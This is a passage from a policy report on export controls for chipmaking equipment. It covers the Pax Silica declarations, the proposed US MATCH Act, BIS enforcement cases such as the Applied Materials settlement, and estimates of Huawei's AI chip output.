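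Most of the important supplier governments now belong to one group, Pax Silica, but they have promised very little on equipment. The founding declaration, reproduced in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, does not mention chipmaking machines. In its closest passage, members "understand the importance" of coordinating how they enforce their respective policies on sensitive technologies. A member can do that without adding a machine to its control list or refusing a licence. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* calls the declaration a non-binding statement of intent that introduces no new semiconductor policy.

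Ten members went a little further by signing the San Francisco Declaration on 15 November 2026. They agreed on shared definitions of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure and planned five working groups, including one on the security of production chains, according to Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026). The definition of sensitive technology covers components, know-how and production processes whose improper transfer could create economic, military or intelligence risks, so it could easily include chipmaking equipment. But the declaration creates no trade restrictions, and any concrete measures depend on later decisions.

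Besides the United States, the signatories were Japan, South Korea, Britain, Australia, India, Singapore, Israel, Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, according to *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology* (Combs, 2026). The Netherlands and Germany, which have authority over ASML's machines and Zeiss's optics respectively, did not sign. Pax Silica gives officials a regular place to negotiate, and the working groups might eventually produce common controls. For now, the 2023 understanding and the national rules that followed it matter much more.

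### How far the EU acts as one

The European Union keeps a common list of dual-use items, but national authorities decide on licence applications, investigate violations and prosecute offenders. A member state can therefore approve every application it receives to export a listed item. According to the CSIS text republished by The Republic of Agora, the European Commission has acknowledged that it lacks the legal power to adopt uniform EU-wide export controls. The EU can restrict named companies through sanctions, but member states must approve these unanimously, so one government with close ties to China could block them.

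National control lists partly fill the gap. The EU publishes its members' lists, and a member state may require a licence to export an item on another member's list. CSIS found that poor consultation and differences in national law made this harder in practice. In September 2025 the Commission added to the common EU list some chipmaking equipment on which Wassenaar members had not reached consensus. Since that November, exporting those items from any member state has required a licence, but national authorities may still apply different licensing policies.

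The Netherlands now wants the EU's help against American pressure. Xinhua reported that the Dutch minister Sjoerdsma planned to raise the MATCH Act with EU trade ministers on 30 November 2026, and that ten Dutch lawmakers proposed asking the Commission to publicly reject the bill's extraterritorial provisions. *Dutch pushback over proposed US curbs on ASML* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relayed Reuters reporting that the minister was also working with the Commission, Germany and France to stop the bill, and would consider European countermeasures if it became law. The EU's Anti-Coercion Instrument allows such measures if a qualified majority of member states supports them. The EU could therefore find it easier to retaliate against the United States over chipmaking equipment than to agree on a single policy for selling that equipment to China.

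## The MATCH Act and its deadline for allies

The Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware Act, or MATCH Act, is a US bill that would give supplier countries a few months to match American controls on chipmaking equipment. The US government would have to apply its own controls to exports from any country that failed to do so. The Dutch government is fighting the bill in Brussels and Washington. On 8 December 2026, a senior House Republican released a negotiated defence bill that included the Act. As of that date, the Act was not law, and neither chamber of Congress had voted on the negotiated text.

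BIS can already do much of this. It claims jurisdiction over foreign machines through the foreign direct product rule, but it exempts Japan, the Netherlands and 31 other countries as a matter of policy. The MATCH Act would replace that discretion with a duty to act by a deadline.

### From review to deadline

The original text of the *MATCH Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) dates from late March. It puts the head of BIS and the secretary of state in charge, in coordination with the departments of defence and energy. All its deadlines run from the day the bill becomes law.

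Within 60 days, the officials must send Congress a list of the machines and Chinese facilities that the controls should cover. They start negotiating with "allied supplier countries" immediately, without waiting for the list. This term covers any friendly country that makes a listed machine or a component for one, so it would probably include Germany and South Korea as well as Japan and the Netherlands. The officials ask each government to impose countrywide controls on the listed machines. They also ask it to require a licence to supply anything to the listed facilities or service equipment there, and to refuse the applications.

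On day 90 they brief Congress on which governments are holding out and what incentives might persuade them.

The main deadline is day 150. By then the United States must have extended its own rules to every listed American machine and every listed facility. The officials must also either certify that all allied supplier countries have adopted the controls or give Congress the names of those that have not. Under the bill, a country can either copy the American rules or adopt other measures with "the same practical effect".

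Without that certification, BIS must claim jurisdiction over listed machines from countries that have not aligned and block the machines' export to China. It must also block those countries' exports of any item, however ordinary, to the listed facilities. BIS could block these exports directly or by restricting American components. For example, it could bar Cymer, ASML's American subsidiary, from supplying light sources for lithography machines bound for China.

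The servicing rule goes further because it applies regardless of which country the engineers come from. If South Korea alone failed to align, Dutch and Japanese engineers would also need American permission to work at the listed fabs, even if their own governments had fully aligned.

The officials can postpone the deadline once, by up to 90 days, if the secretaries of defence and energy agree. They must certify that the delay serves US security even though China may use it to stockpile machines, and that at least one allied government is taking concrete steps to adopt the controls.

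Once a country has aligned, the officials may lift the US controls on its exports. If the country later weakens its rules, they must reimpose the controls within 60 days. The Act expires after five years, but BIS would keep its separate authority under the Export Control Reform Act.

### Which machines the bill covers

The March text covers a machine or component if no country of concern makes it "in high volume" and with capabilities comparable to the global market leader's product. The countries of concern are China, Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba, plus any others that the secretary of state designates from an existing US list.

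A machine would be exempt only if China met both conditions. If a Chinese company sold hundreds of etching machines a year but they performed much worse than the best American model, the American model would still be covered. The same would be true if the Chinese machine were excellent but its maker could build only five a year.

This test aims the controls at machines that China cannot replace. But it requires officials to know how well Chinese machines perform inside Chinese fabs, and the manufacturers have little reason to tell them. The March text also fixes the comparison at the date of enactment, so a machine could stay on the list after China learns to make a good one.

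The bill would cover some machines whatever the test showed, including all immersion DUV lithography machines, "regardless of overlay or other performance characteristics". This would end the distinction between newer immersion machines, which US rules control countrywide, and older ones, which they restrict by user and use. Chinese fabs that make only older chips would also lose access to immersion lithography.

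The March text treats cobalt deposition machines the same way, although BIS had dropped an entry on thin cobalt layers in 2023 for being too broad. The automatic list also includes cryogenic etching machines, which cool the wafer while cutting into it, and machines for making through-silicon vias. Everything else in entries 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 is covered unless the officials decide otherwise.

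The bill exempts existing fabs in China that foreign companies own and operate, such as those of Samsung, SK Hynix and TSMC. A new foreign-owned fab would not qualify.

### How the text softened

Lawmakers began revising the bill within a month. An April committee substitute (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) extended the review to 90 days and narrowed it to "key chokepoint" equipment. In June, Representative Michael Baumgartner, a Washington Republican, offered a version for the annual defence bill. The table compares that version, *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (Baumgartner, 2026), with the March text.

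| | March 2026 text | June 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Review of machines and facilities | 60 days | 90 days, in consultation with allies |
| Deadline for allies | 150 days | 240 days |
| Waiver | One, up to 90 days | One, up to 60 days |
| Latest possible deadline | 240 days | 300 days |
| Licence applications for exports | Policy of denial | Presumption of denial |
| Servicing | Licence required, policy of denial | Licence required |
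| Machines covered automatically | All immersion DUV, cobalt deposition, cryogenic etching and through-silicon-via tools; the rest of 3B001, 3B002 and 3B993 by presumption | 3B001, 3B002 and the lithography part of 3B993 |
| Facilities covered | Advanced fabs, and any site linked to SMIC, YMTC, CXMT, Huawei, Hua Hong or a Chinese toolmaker, even through a research agreement | Advanced fabs, Chinese toolmakers, and SMIC, YMTC and CXMT where US rules already restrict them |
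| Expiry | Five years | Five years |

If the president signed the bill on 31 December 2026, the deadline would fall on 30 May 2027 under the March version and on 28 August under the June version. With the waiver, the June version would give allies until 27 October.

The June amendment still seems to cover every immersion machine. It refers to the lithography paragraph of 3B993 but strikes out one set of parameters, apparently the overlay limits. Less advanced etching and deposition machines in 3B993 are no longer covered automatically, though officials could add them through the test. The test is also less rigid because the comparison is no longer fixed at the date of enactment.

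The change on servicing may matter more than the extra 90 days. A policy of denial would force ASML's engineers to leave the listed fabs, whereas a plain licence requirement would let BIS approve routine repairs and refuse upgrades, or approve nearly everything. Under a reporting clause in Baumgartner's amendment, servicing applications should face "the same standard", but it is unclear whether that means the presumption of denial for exports or equal treatment by all the governments. Either way, much of the decision would move from Congress to BIS, which suspended the Affiliates Rule in 2025 as part of a trade deal with China.

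The narrower list of facilities no longer names Hua Hong, so the company's plants are covered only if they make advanced chips. Officials would again have to find out what each plant makes, and public descriptions may be out of date.

The June version is more forceful in other respects. It lists ways to apply US controls abroad, including withdrawing allied countries' exemptions and using General Prohibition 10, the provision McGuire had proposed for servicing. BIS would also have to write to the chief executives of foreign toolmakers to explain their obligations under US law and the penalties for breaking it.

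Under the amendment's final clause, nothing in the section directs officials to adopt unilateral controls when an ally's controls do not have the same practical effect. The clause probably exists to protect American toolmakers from losing sales to foreign rivals. But an administration that disliked the Act could use it to argue that the US need not tighten its rules until the allies had tightened theirs, which would leave the deadline with little force.

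The version in the defence bill is also softer than the original. McGuire said in *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions* (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026) that it would still ban the use of US technology in exports of several critical advanced tools that China can now buy. The article does not give the new deadlines or the servicing terms.

### The route through Congress

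The House bill, H.R. 8170, has support from both parties, and its cosponsors include Democrats Maggie Goodlander and Suhas Subramanyam. Its supporters tied it to the National Defense Authorization Act because Congress has passed that defence bill every year for more than half a century.

In July 2026, senators moved to add the MATCH Act to the defence bill along with two measures on AI chips, according to a news report republished by Senator Jim Banks's office (2026). The AI Overwatch Act would give Congress a say over chip exports, and the Chip Security Act would make companies track their chips abroad. The defence bill was unusually contentious. The House passed its version by only 216 votes to 212, with most Democrats opposed because of the war in Iran (Lee, 2026, *House Passes $1.15 Trillion Defense Spending Bill*).

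Accounts from early December seemed to conflict. On 3 December Tim Scott, chair of the Senate Banking Committee, agreed to attach all three chip measures. He was the last lawmaker whose approval they needed, according to *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026). But IO+ reported on the morning of 8 December that the Democratic senator Ruben Gallego considered the MATCH Act too broad and thought it might be delayed until 2027 if Congress could not amend it in time.

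The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), stamped 5:30 p.m. on 8 December and released that evening, includes the MATCH Act, as Shepardson and Freifeld confirm. They reported that the House could vote on the bill that week. The Senate would also have to pass it, and the president would have to sign it.

The president's support is uncertain. Before the negotiated bill came out, Semafor reported that the White House opposed all three chip measures. But refusing to sign would mean blocking a defence bill of more than 4,000 pages over a small part of it.

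### Supporters and opponents

Baumgartner says the Act would keep the world's most advanced chipmaking machines out of China. The March and June texts both justify the controls on military grounds, stating that AI is changing the balance of power and that the United States should align its controls with its allies' to prevent gaps. Neither text addresses how to test or limit AI systems. Three conservative groups, including American Compass, urged House leaders to keep the chip measures in the final bill. These measures faced significant opposition in the technology industry.

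The Dutch government formally rejected the bill in November (IO+, *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls*, 2026). It called the bill's reach over ASML's sales to China "unacceptable between partners" (Stanciuc, *Netherlands calls US bid to curb ASML exports unacceptable*, 2026). Prime Minister Rob Jetten then announced a direct appeal to Congress. Trade minister Sjoerdsma arranged talks in Washington for 9 and 10 December, a trip that The Hague Insider's *Dutch minister rushes to Washington to stop US MATCH Act chip restrictions* (2026) called a last-minute effort.

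The European Commission supports the Dutch on the principle that allies should agree on export restrictions through consultation and not impose them on one another. Trade commissioner Maroš Šefčovič took this position in early December, according to IO+. It does not require the Commission to oppose tighter controls on China.

ASML is the most obviously exposed company. IO+'s *ASML klem tussen VS en China door MATCH Act* (2026) estimates that up to $9 billion of its revenue is at stake. The bill could also affect the Japanese companies Canon, Nikon and Tokyo Electron. Japan's position is harder than the Dutch debate suggests, because its companies make so many kinds of machine that almost any addition to the list would affect one of them.

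China also objected when senators moved to add the measures to the defence bill in July, denouncing them as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

### Whether a deadline would bring allies in

The argument for a deadline is that it reduces what an ally gains by waiting. In the earlier example, an American and a Japanese company each sell a Chinese fab $50 million of etching machines a year. If only the United States bans these sales, the Japanese company can double its own to $100 million. Under the MATCH Act, the United States would try to stop the Japanese sales if Japan had not banned them by the deadline. If it succeeded completely, Japan would gain nothing by holding out, whereas adopting the same controls would let it keep control of its own licensing.

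The argument depends on how well the United States could enforce its controls. If Japan expected the controls to stop only half the sales, the Japanese company would still gain $50 million a year by waiting, before any penalties.

The threat is most credible for immersion lithography. BIS could cut off the supply of Cymer's light sources without help from Dutch customs, but it would need Japan's cooperation because Gigaphoton makes competing lasers there.

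It is much less credible for servicing and ordinary parts. An engineer can advise a fab by phone or send a software update, so there is no shipment to stop. The United States would need allied governments to collect records, question companies and prosecute offenders. A government that regarded the American rule as coercion might do none of this, or might forbid its companies to comply, as Britain did in 1982. Allied goodwill therefore matters most for controls on servicing and parts, which could do the most to limit China's existing production.

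The deadline may also be too short for allies that want to cooperate. After the US controls of October 2022, Japan took nine months to put its own rules into effect and the Netherlands took eleven. The June version allows about eight months, or ten with the waiver, and requires them to do more. The Dutch government would have to restrict supplies and servicing for particular fabs, but Dutch law mostly does not let it restrict named buyers outside EU sanctions. It could add machines to its national list within months, but a new law or unanimous EU sanctions could easily take longer. The allowance for measures with the same practical effect would help only if Washington interpreted it generously.

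With a longer deadline, Chinese companies could use the extra months to stockpile machines, as they did in the summer of 2023. Both versions require officials to report on how they are preventing stockpiling if they use the waiver, but not during the original 150 or 240 days. The United States could limit stockpiling by asking allies to freeze new sales of immersion machines during negotiations.

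Chen and Tozzi (2026), in *Creating Effective Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment*, argue that the United States must rally its partners. A deadline can be part of that effort if the partners also have something to gain. Both versions of the MATCH Act require officials to assess possible incentives, but neither provides money or guarantees access to the American market. The main reward for aligning is relief from the US controls. Officials "may" grant that relief, but they must reimpose the controls if a country backslides. A Dutch minister who accepted these terms could not promise parliament that American jurisdiction over ASML's exports would end. Congress could fix this simply by requiring officials to lift the controls once a country has aligned.

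## How the controls are enforced

Several parties could notice that the sale of a chipmaking machine to a Chinese fab breaks the rules. The exporter checks the buyer, BIS decides on any licence, and customs officers can stop the shipment. US officials may visit the fab later, and the engineers who service the machine often know more about how it is used than anyone else outside the fab. If they all miss the problem, investigators may still reconstruct the sale years later from company records.

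BIS has few people to enforce the controls. Its enforcement unit had $122 million and 299 positions in fiscal year 2026, including 25 officials stationed abroad, the bureau's head told Congress (Kessler 2026, *FY27 BIS Budget*). He said the unit had more cases and leads than it could handle, and asked for $301 million, 669 positions and 65 officials abroad for 2027. The whole bureau had $235 million in 2026 and requested $450 million, according to the legal news site Mondaq.

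More money would not solve every problem. GAO, the congressional audit office, found that BIS had no long-term workforce plan and had last done bureau-wide workforce planning in 2016. The Heritage Foundation's *The $122 Million That Can Protect America’s Technological Edge* describes computer systems from 2006 and 2008 and a single officer covering all of South-East Asia and Australia.

### Before the machine leaves

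The exporter's compliance staff classify the machine, compare the buyer's name with the government's lists and look for warning signs. They can see the contract, the delivery address and whatever the customer has told the sales team. Their checks often fail for simple reasons, such as not knowing that a rule applies.

Coastal PVA Technology, a California company, sold brushes used in chipmaking to two SMIC subsidiaries on the Entity List, both directly and through distributors. The brushes were not on any control list, but selling them to these subsidiaries required a licence. Coastal had no formal compliance procedures, and an executive told BIS that the company had not known the sales were illegal. It settled in April 2026 for just over $1.5 million, according to Kharon. Three months earlier, BIS had fined the German company Exyte $1.5 million over its Chinese subsidiary's dealings with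 SMIC. The goods were already in China, and the subsidiary did not realise that transferring them from a Chinese distributor to a Chinese customer could require an American licence.

Exporters have more trouble checking sales made through distributors, because the distributor knows the final customer and the exporter may not. A lawyer interviewed by Kharon said that until recently, exporters could insist that Chinese distributors name their customers. This became harder in 2026, when Beijing told Chinese businesses to ignore US sanctions on some independent oil refineries.

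If the exporter applies for a licence, BIS officials see the application and its supporting documents. For some exports to China, these include an end-user statement from the Chinese commerce ministry, according to the International Trade Administration's *China Country Commercial Guide*. The officials still depend heavily on what the buyer says it will do, and they never see sales made without a licence application.

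Delay is another weakness. The Bureau of Industry and Security processed about 30,500 licence applications in 2025 and took 62 days on average, two days longer than in 2024, according to its *Annual Report to Congress Fiscal Year 2025*. Difficult applications can take far longer, and a company that fears losing a customer has a reason to look for a way around the licence requirement.

Customs officers at American ports see the exporter's declaration, which describes the goods and names the recipient. BIS reported 705 detentions and 232 seizures of goods of all kinds in fiscal year 2025. An officer can hold a crate addressed to a listed company, but cannot tell by looking at an etching machine whether its gas valves switch in under 300 milliseconds. American officers never see a machine shipped directly from Malaysia to Shanghai, so stopping it would be up to Malaysian customs, who enforce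 Malaysian law.

### Visits in China

After delivery, BIS can check on a machine by visiting the buyer. Analysts use shipping records, licence files and intelligence reports to identify risky shipments. An export control officer then visits to confirm that the buyer still has the goods and is using them as intended. If the officer finds a breach, the analysts should open an investigative lead and put the buyer on a watch list. The buyer should also go on the watch list if the officer could not complete the check.

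BIS completed 1,840 checks in 73 countries in fiscal year 2025, all but 54 of them after shipment. The Commerce Department Office of Inspector General's *Audit of the Bureau of Industry and Security’s Enforcement Efforts* (2026) reports that in fiscal year 2024, BIS selected 174 of about 1.79 million exports to China and Hong Kong for a check after shipment, or about one in 10,000. Most exports are harmless and BIS concentrates on the risky ones, so the rate is not as bad as it sounds.

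BIS also lost track of some of the 642 checks it had approved over five years. When the auditors looked, 99 were still open. Officers had never carried out 23. Most of the other 76 had taken place, but analysts had not closed the files on time, and half had been open for more than a year. In 13 cases BIS had therefore not put Chinese companies on the watch list when it should have. Its software could not alert supervisors to overdue checks, and managers learned of the backlog from the auditors. BIS accepted the recommendations but rejected the broader finding that it had not done enough to enforce controls on China, because the audit covered only one of its enforcement tools.

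American officials have no legal power to enter a Chinese fab without the Chinese government's consent. The two governments agreed on procedures for end-use checks in 2004, but by 2022 China had allowed no checks for more than two years, according to a BIS official quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Has Completed Over 130 China End-Use Checks Since UVL Policy Change* (2024).

BIS then began penalizing Chinese companies when checks were refused. If BIS cannot complete a check within 60 days, it can put the company on its Unverified List. If the check is still incomplete after another 60 days, BIS starts the process of moving the company to the Entity List, according to FinIntegrity's *Unverified and Unsure* (2024). Within two months of the new policy, the head of BIS reported a "change in attitude" at the Chinese commerce ministry, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Seeing ‘Better'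 End-Use Checks in China, Expects No Big Changes* (2022). BIS completed more than 130 checks in China over the following year.

China could withdraw its cooperation again. In June 2026 a notice from its commerce ministry expanded a system for reporting violations of China's export controls, according to CMS's *China expands reporting regime for export control and adds 14 EU entities*. Violations that can be reported include accepting a foreign government's on-site check without authorisation, according to TIMEWELL. The notice covers strategic minerals, not chipmaking equipment, but Beijing could apply the same approach to fabs.

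Even a successful visit proves little about how a fab will use a machine that can make both older and more advanced chips. An officer can read the serial number and confirm that the machine is in the right building, but cannot know which chips the fab will make after the visit.

### Affiliates and shared sites

Suppose a listed chipmaker helps set up a new company, which buys machines for a 28 nm fab next door. The new company is not listed, so a supplier can legally sell it ordinary equipment. The two fabs may later share engineers and spare parts, or send each other wafers for particular steps. The machines stay at the address on the invoice, so a visiting officer would find them where they should be.

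The supplier would still break the end-use rule if it knew the new building was used in advanced production. But investigators would have to prove that the supplier knew, and it may have seen only a business plan and a clean room.

Applied Materials kept shipping products to unlisted SMIC affiliates after BIS listed SMIC in 2020, and BIS did not bring charges over those sales. The suspended Affiliates Rule would cover some of these companies, but not a neighbouring fab with independent shareholders. To restrict sales to that fab, BIS would have to list it by name or establish what happens inside it.

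### Trade data and service logs

Investigators can look for violations in trade data without going to China. Customs agencies worldwide record chipmaking machines under a common tariff heading, 8486, and publish the totals. If Malaysia's imports of American etching machines doubled when no new fab had opened there, and its exports of such machines to China then rose by a similar amount, investigators would have good reason to look into the companies involved.

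This would not be proof, because Malaysia also makes equipment and the tariff heading covers both restricted and ordinary machines. Shipping records for individual companies are more useful because they can show, for example, that a distributor with no engineers has started importing machines that need expert installation.

The manufacturer knows each machine's serial number and where it was installed, and its engineers log repairs, replacement parts and software versions. It has reason to be suspicious if a customer wants a machine's parts delivered to a different city, or uses them much faster than its stated production requires. Lithography machines are especially hard to move unnoticed because they need specialist recalibration afterwards.

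But companies hold these logs, and BIS may see them only if it asks. A toolmaker that depends on Chinese sales has little reason to search its own records for signs of violations, and a fab can refuse remote connections or keep its production settings secret. The lawyers Payne and Sivakumar write in *Semiconductor Manufacturing Equipment* that BIS is paying more attention to servicing and software support. However, when US companies stopped servicing advanced Chinese fabs in 2022, the fabs lost expert help, but the companies also lost most of their ability to see what was happening to their machines.

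### The Applied Materials settlement

In February 2026 Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million for supplying SMIC with the main modules of ion implanters, which fire ions into silicon, without the required licences. The modules belonged to entry 3B991, so the sales needed licences only because SMIC was the buyer.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Order Relating to Applied Materials Inc. and Applied Materials Korea* draws on the company's internal documents. Applied had long built the modules in Gloucester, Massachusetts, and shipped them directly to SMIC. In spring 2020, expecting new restrictions on Chinese customers, it began planning a "dual-build" process. Applied would build part of the equipment in Gloucester and send it, with the remaining parts, to its South Korean subsidiary, which would finish and test the equipment and send it to SMIC.

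BIS told Applied on 25 September 2020 that it needed a licence to supply SMIC with equipment of this kind. The next day an Applied manager told staff that "we need to go into hyper drive" on South Korea. The company applied for licences but worried that SMIC would turn to foreign competitors while the applications were pending. Between March 2021 and June 2022 it sent SMIC equipment for 54 implanters through South Korea. BIS also charged the company with two attempted shipments.

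Applied's compliance team believed that the work in South Korea "substantially transformed" the equipment into a foreign product. Customs officials use a test of this kind to decide where a product comes from. If the implanters were South Korean, Applied would need a licence only under the de minimis or foreign direct product rule. The de minimis rule would probably not have applied, since it does not count American parts that need a licence only because of who the buyer is.

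BIS rejected the argument because the Export Administration Regulations contain no substantial transformation test. Applied had started making the equipment in the United States to fill SMIC's orders, and had sent nearly all the remaining parts from Gloucester. The equipment was therefore still of US origin, however many hours South Korean workers spent assembling and testing it, and the de minimis rule did not apply. The decision leaves it somewhat unclear how much foreign content and production would have made the equipment South Korean, although BIS's newer rules on foreign-made machines cover many such sales.

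Applied Materials (2026) attributed the shipments to a "misunderstanding" of the regulations, and the BIS order uses the same word. But Applied created the South Korean process only for SMIC and kept shipping to all its other customers from Gloucester. Its computer system blocked shipments to SMIC, and staff overrode the blocks when a shipment passed their substantial transformation checklist. Staff may have sincerely believed their legal theory, but the company had a strong commercial reason to believe it.

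The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) valued the equipment at $126,250,150 and set the penalty at twice that, $252,500,300. This was the legal maximum and the second-largest penalty BIS had ever imposed, according to its *Applied Materials to Pay $252 Million Penalty to BIS* (2026). The compliance staff and executives responsible no longer work for Applied Materials. The company must also complete two audits of its equipment exports to China. If it fails, BIS can activate a suspended three-year ban on its exports. The ban would be far more damaging than the fine because the company earned about 90% of its revenue abroad at the time.

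### Enforcement in other supplier countries

The Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan also prosecute illegal exports, and some of their maximum penalties are severe.

| | Who issues licences | Who investigates | Heaviest penalties for export offences |
|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | A customs office, under foreign ministry policy | Customs and the fiscal crime agency FIOD | Six years in prison; for companies, up to 10% of annual turnover |
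| Japan | Economy ministry | Police and customs | Ten years in prison; for companies, ¥1 billion or five times the value of the goods |
| South Korea | Trade ministry | Customs, police and prosecutors | Seven years in prison or a fine of five times the value |
| Taiwan | Economy ministry's trade agency | Investigation Bureau and prosecutors | Five years in prison |

Relative to the value of the goods, the law allows larger fines in Japan and South Korea than in the United States. But none of the four is known to have imposed a penalty like Applied's on a toolmaker for selling to an advanced Chinese fab. One likely reason is that Japan and the Netherlands have no equivalent of the Entity List for chipmakers, so many such sales are legal there.

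The best-known cases in these countries have more often involved leaked information or the recruitment of engineers than shipments of machines. In July 2025 a Dutch court sentenced a former employee of ASML and the chipmaker NXP to three years in prison for passing information to Russia. South Korean courts have imprisoned former employees of Semes, Samsung's toolmaking subsidiary, over wafer-cleaning technology that went to China. In March 2025 Taiwanese investigators announced that they were investigating whether SMIC had used a company registered in Samoa as cover to recruit engineers in Taiwan. South Korea and Taiwan have a commercial reason to pursue such cases, since the stolen technology would help their companies' competitors.

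Japan has a reason to be careful with export prosecutions. In 2020 police arrested three men from Ohkawara Kakohki, a small machinery company, on suspicion of illegally exporting spray dryers that could help make biological weapons. Prosecutors dropped the case the following year, after one of the men died of cancer. In 2025 the Tokyo High Court ruled that the investigation was unlawful. The case depended on whether the dryers met the technical description on the control list, and many of the chipmaking rules require the same kind of judgement.

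### Whether penalties deter

A company thinking only about money would compare the profit on an illegal sale with the likely fine:

expected fine = chance of a penalty × size of the penalty

Suppose a toolmaker's profit on a sale is 45% of the price. If it expects a fine of twice the price, the sale stops being worthwhile once the chance of a penalty exceeds 22.5%. If it expects a fine of only half the price, the chance has to exceed 90%. BIS imposed a fine of half the sale price in June 2026, when the German company Bosch agreed to pay $36 million over $72 million of sales to Huawei (Morales, 2026, *Bosch to pay $36 million penalty for $72 million in ‘illicit’ sales*).

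Nobody knows how likely a violation is to be penalized, because undetected violations can't be counted. The rate of end-use checks is a poor guide, since investigators also use company records, tips and shipping data. But BIS completed only 53 administrative cases across all industries in fiscal year 2025, so a company could reasonably think it would probably escape a penalty.

At the same 45% margin, Applied would have made about $57 million on the equipment, less than a quarter of the fine. But Applied was also trying to protect the rest of its business with SMIC, which it valued at more than $1 billion a year. A 45% profit on that business would cover the fine in about seven months. The fine may therefore deter less than its size suggests, especially since Applied paid it almost five years after the first shipment. Executives may care more about losing their jobs than about a fine on the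 company. Those who knowingly take part in smuggling can go to prison, but intent is hard to prove when a company's own specialists have said that a sale is legal.

The administration wants Congress to raise the maximum fine, which is currently twice the value of the sale or about $374,000, whichever is higher. In *Strengthening Export Control Enforcement*, Peters (2026), the head of export enforcement, compared the $374,000 with the roughly $1.2 million allowed for arms export violations. Raising it to that level would increase the maximum fine for cheap parts but not for a $4 million machine, for which BIS can already impose a fine of $8 million. To deter illegal sales of expensive machines, Congress would have to raise the multiple or BIS would have to catch more violators.

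BIS points to a rise in penalties, including criminal ones, from about $16 million in 2024 to $324 million in 2025. These totals depend heavily on a few large cases. The design-software company Cadence alone accounted for $95 million of the $108 million in administrative penalties in 2025. Higher totals also do not prove that companies are complying better, because if enforcement deterred every violation, there would be no fines.

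Coastal said it didn't know it was breaking the law, and fines do little to deter companies in that position. Training would help more, but the government has been doing less of it, according to CSIS's *Trump Administration Ratchets Up Export Control Penalties* (2026). BIS did answer 35,516 phone and email enquiries in fiscal year 2025, about 15% more than the year before, but a company has to suspect that a rule applies before it will ask.

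Penalties work best against companies like Applied Materials, which have American assets and need to keep exporting. A small distributor in China with no property in the United States can ignore a fine, or close and reopen under another name. To stop such a distributor from diverting a machine, the manufacturer has to find out who the real customer is before shipping it.

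## What the controls have done to China's AI chip production

Without the best machines, a Chinese fab should make fewer and worse AI chips. With fewer machines, it processes fewer wafers, and multipatterning on older machines slows production and ruins more chips. The patterns are also coarser than EUV can print, so each working chip has fewer transistors and less computing power.

Epoch AI, a research group, estimated in September 2026 that Huawei would make about a quarter as many AI chips that year as the American designer Nvidia, each with roughly a seventh of the computing power. Multiplied together, these fractions mean that Huawei's chips would provide a little under 4% of the total computing power of Nvidia's. Independent analysts mostly agree that Chinese production is small, but it is much harder to tell how much of the shortfall comes from the equipment controls.

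### Estimating output

Chinese companies publish little about how many AI chips they make, so analysts estimate output from the production line:

finished chips = wafers × dies per wafer × yield ÷ dies per chip × packaging yield

A die is one piece of silicon cut from the wafer, and yield is the share of dies that work. Huawei's newer AI processors, which it sells under the name Ascend, each contain two main dies. Packaging yield is the share of chips that survive assembly. The supply of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) sets a separate limit on chips that use it:

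maximum chips = HBM stacks available ÷ stacks per chip

*Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* (Patel, Kourabi et al., 2025) puts SMIC's capacity for chips of 7 nm and below at 60,000 wafers a month in 2026. If SMIC gave a tenth of that to the Ascend 950, Huawei's flagship AI chip of 2026, it would process 72,000 wafers a year. Epoch AI puts the area of each die at about 400 square millimetres, so about 140 fit on a wafer, and the year's wafers would hold roughly 10 million dies.

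The yield depends heavily on the size of the die, because a larger die is more likely to contain a defect. If defects occur at random:

yield of large die = (yield of small die)^(large area ÷ small area)

Epoch AI gives the example of a 137 mm² Huawei phone chip with an assumed yield of 70%. The same process would yield 0.70^(400 ÷ 137), or about 35%, for a 400 mm² Ascend 950 die, and 12% for an 800 mm² die. This is probably why Huawei cut its dies from about 665 mm² in the Ascend 910C, its best chip of 2025, to 400 mm² in the 950.

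The table shows how many chips SMIC's 10 million dies would produce at different yields, if 80% of chips survived packaging.

| Yield | Working dies | Finished chips |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 2.0 million | 0.8 million |
| 35% | 3.5 million | 1.4 million |
| 50% | 5.0 million | 2.0 million |

SMIC does not publish its yields. Tom's Hardware's *Cambricon targets 500,000 AI chips in 2026* reports that Cambricon, a smaller Chinese AI chip designer, gets a yield of only about 20% at SMIC. Sohail's *SMIC’s Current 5nm Yields Rumored To Be In The 60-70 Percent Range* relays a disputed rumour of 60% to 70%. Both figures could be true if the rumour refers to phone chips of about 137 mm², because the formula converts 60% to 70% at that size into 23% to 35% for a die the size of the Ascend 950's.

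The number of wafers is just as uncertain. TrendForce's *China Reportedly Aims to Boost 7nm, 5nm Output Fivefold in Two Years* (2026), citing Nikkei, puts China's output of relatively advanced chips at under 20,000 wafers, presumably per month. Patel and colleagues expected SMIC alone to have capacity for 45,000 a month by the end of 2025. Fabs can run below capacity, which may explain some of the gap. Still, starting the example from 20,000 wafers a month instead of 60,000 would cut every row of the table by two-thirds.

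For now, the supply of memory matters more than either uncertainty. Epoch AI estimates that Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory (HBM) can equip only about 240,000 Ascend chips in 2026, less than a third of the lowest figure in the table.

### SMIC's best process

SMIC has advanced beyond its first 7 nm process despite the Dutch refusal to sell China EUV machines, which some supporters of the controls may have hoped would stop Chinese progress there. TechInsights' *SMIC N+3 Confirmed* reports that Huawei's Kirin 9030 phone processor uses SMIC's newest process, N+3. N+3 is denser than SMIC's earlier processes but still much less dense than the 5 nm processes of TSMC and Samsung.

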